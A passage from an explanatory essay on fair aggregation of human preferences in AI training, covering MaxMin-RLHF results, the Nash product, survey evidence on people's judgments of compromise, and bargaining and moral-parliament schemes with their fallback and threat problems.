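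| Training method | Larger group | Smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row because the MaxMin model seems to have learned from equal groups. The smaller group's advantage there is 8 points, which could easily shrink or grow in a test with more than 50 prompts.

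Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups came close to parity. The method learns each group's tastes only from that group's labels, and it can't protect the worst-off group if its estimate of that group's tastes is poor.

Their remedy assumes that groups share some underlying traits and differ in how much they care about each. The system learns the traits from everyone's data and uses a group's own labels only to learn how much that group cares about each trait. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. If the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to the original.

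Under the Bradley–Terry model, more data on people's choices wouldn't establish which group is worst off. Choices in the model depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model fits that group's choices exactly as well, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose the zero point of each group's reward scale by some other means, and that decision can determine whom the system helps.

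Brodkey and colleagues avoid this comparison by judging each group only against its own best possible result, so a group that is hard to please doesn't set the standard for everyone else. Their method guarantees less when interests conflict, because a group's share of its own best possible result doesn't measure how badly off its members are. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies fairness earlier, using a measure of welfare across different kinds of people to decide whose feedback to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

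### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash product multiplies people's utilities, each measured from a stated zero point di:

W(x) = (u1(x) − d1) × (u2(x) − d2) × ... × (un(x) − dn)

When the zero point is 0, the product is 16 for (4, 4) and 0 for each lopsided option. Halpern and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but with two users the first answer has a product of 4 and the second has a product of 3.

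Multiplying utilities removes the need for a common unit. If the clerk doubles the ten street residents' utilities, every plan's product grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and B still wins. For the same reason, a monster that gets 100 times as much from each unit as its neighbours receives only an equal share.

That protection also prevents the product from responding to real differences in need. Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a painkiller, and each dose relieves 10 points of pain in Ann or 1 point in Ben. If both start from zero, the product is highest when each gets five doses, which relieves 55 points in total, although giving all ten to Ann would relieve 100.

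The result now depends on the choice of zero point, as the weighted sum's result depended on the choice of unit. In the delivery example, everyone starts at 20. If the system measures utilities from a point 30 lower, so that everyone starts at 50, plan A has the highest Nash product. If it measures them from a point 13 higher, so that everyone starts at 7, plan A leaves the ten below zero, and C has a higher product than B.

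Measuring from the present situation makes all three plans awkward to score, though it seems the natural choice. Option C's product is zero because it multiplies a hundred zeros. Option A multiplies 90 gains of 2 by ten losses of −12, and the minus signs cancel because ten is even, so the product is huge. A program that only compared products would therefore pick A. To prevent this, the system has to exclude any plan that puts someone below zero, which leaves only C. Each of the ten then has a veto, as under a harm floor of zero.

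*GTAlign* (2025) trains language models using a joint welfare score, which is the square root of the product of the user's score and the model's score. A conversation with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, while one with scores of 4 and 4 gets 4, even though the first has the higher sum. If either score is zero, the joint score is zero.

The Nash product and maximin both need more than one comparison per person, because single comparisons can't show whether people are generally indifferent between two answers or evenly split into strongly opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the different types of user, and the system can then use any of these rules.

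### What people choose as a compromise

Moore and colleagues tested which rule matches people's judgments. They asked American adults on Mechanical Turk to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. A proposal might reduce the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or it might add years of life. Participants chose the proposal that was the "best compromise".

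In one scenario, the savings per visit were:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three has the highest product. The main test used 18 scenarios in which the rules gave different results, and collected 216 answers in each of four versions. Some participants saw an area chart, in which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart, in which the proposal with the highest product has the largest volume. The rest saw both charts or neither.

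| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Found the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing would produce 33% in every cell. People favoured the product even when the chart was designed to highlight the sum. Without charts, they chose the option the rules agreed on only 42% of the time, so many of them probably struggled with the numbers. A preregistered test with more varied numbers produced results in the same direction. Participants also favoured the product when it disagreed with maximin or with a sum that penalises inequality.

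This is good evidence that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for multiplying interests. The word "compromise" prompts people to look for something everyone can accept, and they might answer differently if asked for the "best policy". The result also depends on counting only the new savings. If each group already had $50 in savings and the product included them, proposal two would score 51 × 151 × 151, or about 1.16 million, against 1.03 million for proposal three. Participants who still chose the even split would then not be choosing the proposal with the highest Nash product.

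The choice between the two rules may also rarely matter. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets, the rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 Moral Machine cases (about 0.7%) and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas. A system that makes millions of decisions would still encounter many such cases, and one that searches for extreme options might encounter more.

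### Bargaining and parliaments

The product comes from a theory of bargaining. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can agree on any of a range of outcomes, including lotteries, and who each get a known fallback if they don't agree. He proved that maximising the product of their gains over the fallback is the only rule that meets four conditions: the result must be efficient, treat people in identical positions alike, not depend on anyone's zero or unit, and not change when options that nobody chose are removed. Shifting someone's zero makes no difference because their fallback shifts with it.

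Some people reject the last condition. Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten hours on a machine, each hour is worth a point to whoever gets it, and Ben can use at most five. Nash's rule gives them five hours each. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule gives each person the same fraction of the most he or she could get. Ann could get ten hours and Ben five, so she gets about 6.7 and he gets about 3.3.

Both rules depend on what each person gets if talks fail, so people can gain by making threats. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 points, and each gets nothing without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 5 each. If Ben can make Ann lose 6 points when talks fail, without gaining or losing any himself, the rule gives him 8 and Ann 2, and he never has to carry out the threat.

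A parliament lets people bargain over many questions at once. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed one for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates for each theory, but delegates can also represent people. Suppose each of the hundred residents has a delegate, and a proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the votes. The delegates must settle ten questions, including whether to choose delivery plan A or B. The ten street residents each have 7 points at stake on the delivery plan and 1 on each of the other questions, while their neighbours each have 1 point at stake on the delivery plan and 1.5 on each of the others.

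Without a deal, the ten have a 10% chance of winning each question. They can offer to side with their neighbours on the other nine in return for a unanimous vote for plan B. Each of the ten gains 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points on average and gives up 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. Each neighbour gives up 0.9 points and gains 9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.35. Everyone is better off, and nobody had to compare a neighbour's point with a street resident's, because each person weighed only their own gains and losses. Under ordinary majority voting, the ten would lose every vote, so they would have nothing to offer.

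Moore and colleagues report that Newberry and Ord thought the Nash product had many of the virtues of their parliament. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt preferred the sum and criticised the product as too conservative. The veto in the delivery example is an extreme case of that conservatism, since it rules out any plan that takes someone below the fallback, however much others would gain.

A parliament for a powerful AI also needs a fallback in case the delegates can't agree, and one proposal is random dictatorship. That rule gives people no reason to misstate their preferences, but Cederborg objects that using it as the fallback gives the most bargaining power to those who would do the most harm.

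Suppose Ann and Ben are again dividing 10 points, and either of them would keep all 10 as dictator. The fallback is then worth 5 points to each, so an even split is the only deal that neither would refuse. But suppose that Ben, as dictator, would also hurt Ann by 12 points out of spite. Her fallback drops to −1 while his stays at 5, so Nash's rule gives him 8 points and her 2. If he would hurt her by 20 points, he gets all 10. Unlike the earlier threat, this one needs no bluffing, because an AI that knows what Ben wants would automatically include it in the fallback.

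With eight billion people, one person's cruel wish has a one in eight billion chance of being carried out. To leave everyone else one point worse off on average, that person would have to want something eight billion points worse for each of them. If there is a limit to how much anyone can suffer, a lone sadist may have little power. But Chappell and Parfit doubted that such a limit exists, and a powerful AI might be able to prolong suffering for as long as someone wished. The threat is also much larger if many people share the same cruel wish. If 1% of people would have the AI punish everyone outside their religion, the fallback gives each outsider a 1% chance of that punishment, and the outsiders' delegates would concede a great deal to avoid it.

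Using the present situation as the fallback removes this threat, but then anyone who would lose from a plan can block it. This fallback also favours people who are comfortable today. If a deal could bring clean water to a village, a distant billionaire can hold out for better terms because the villagers need the deal far more urgently.
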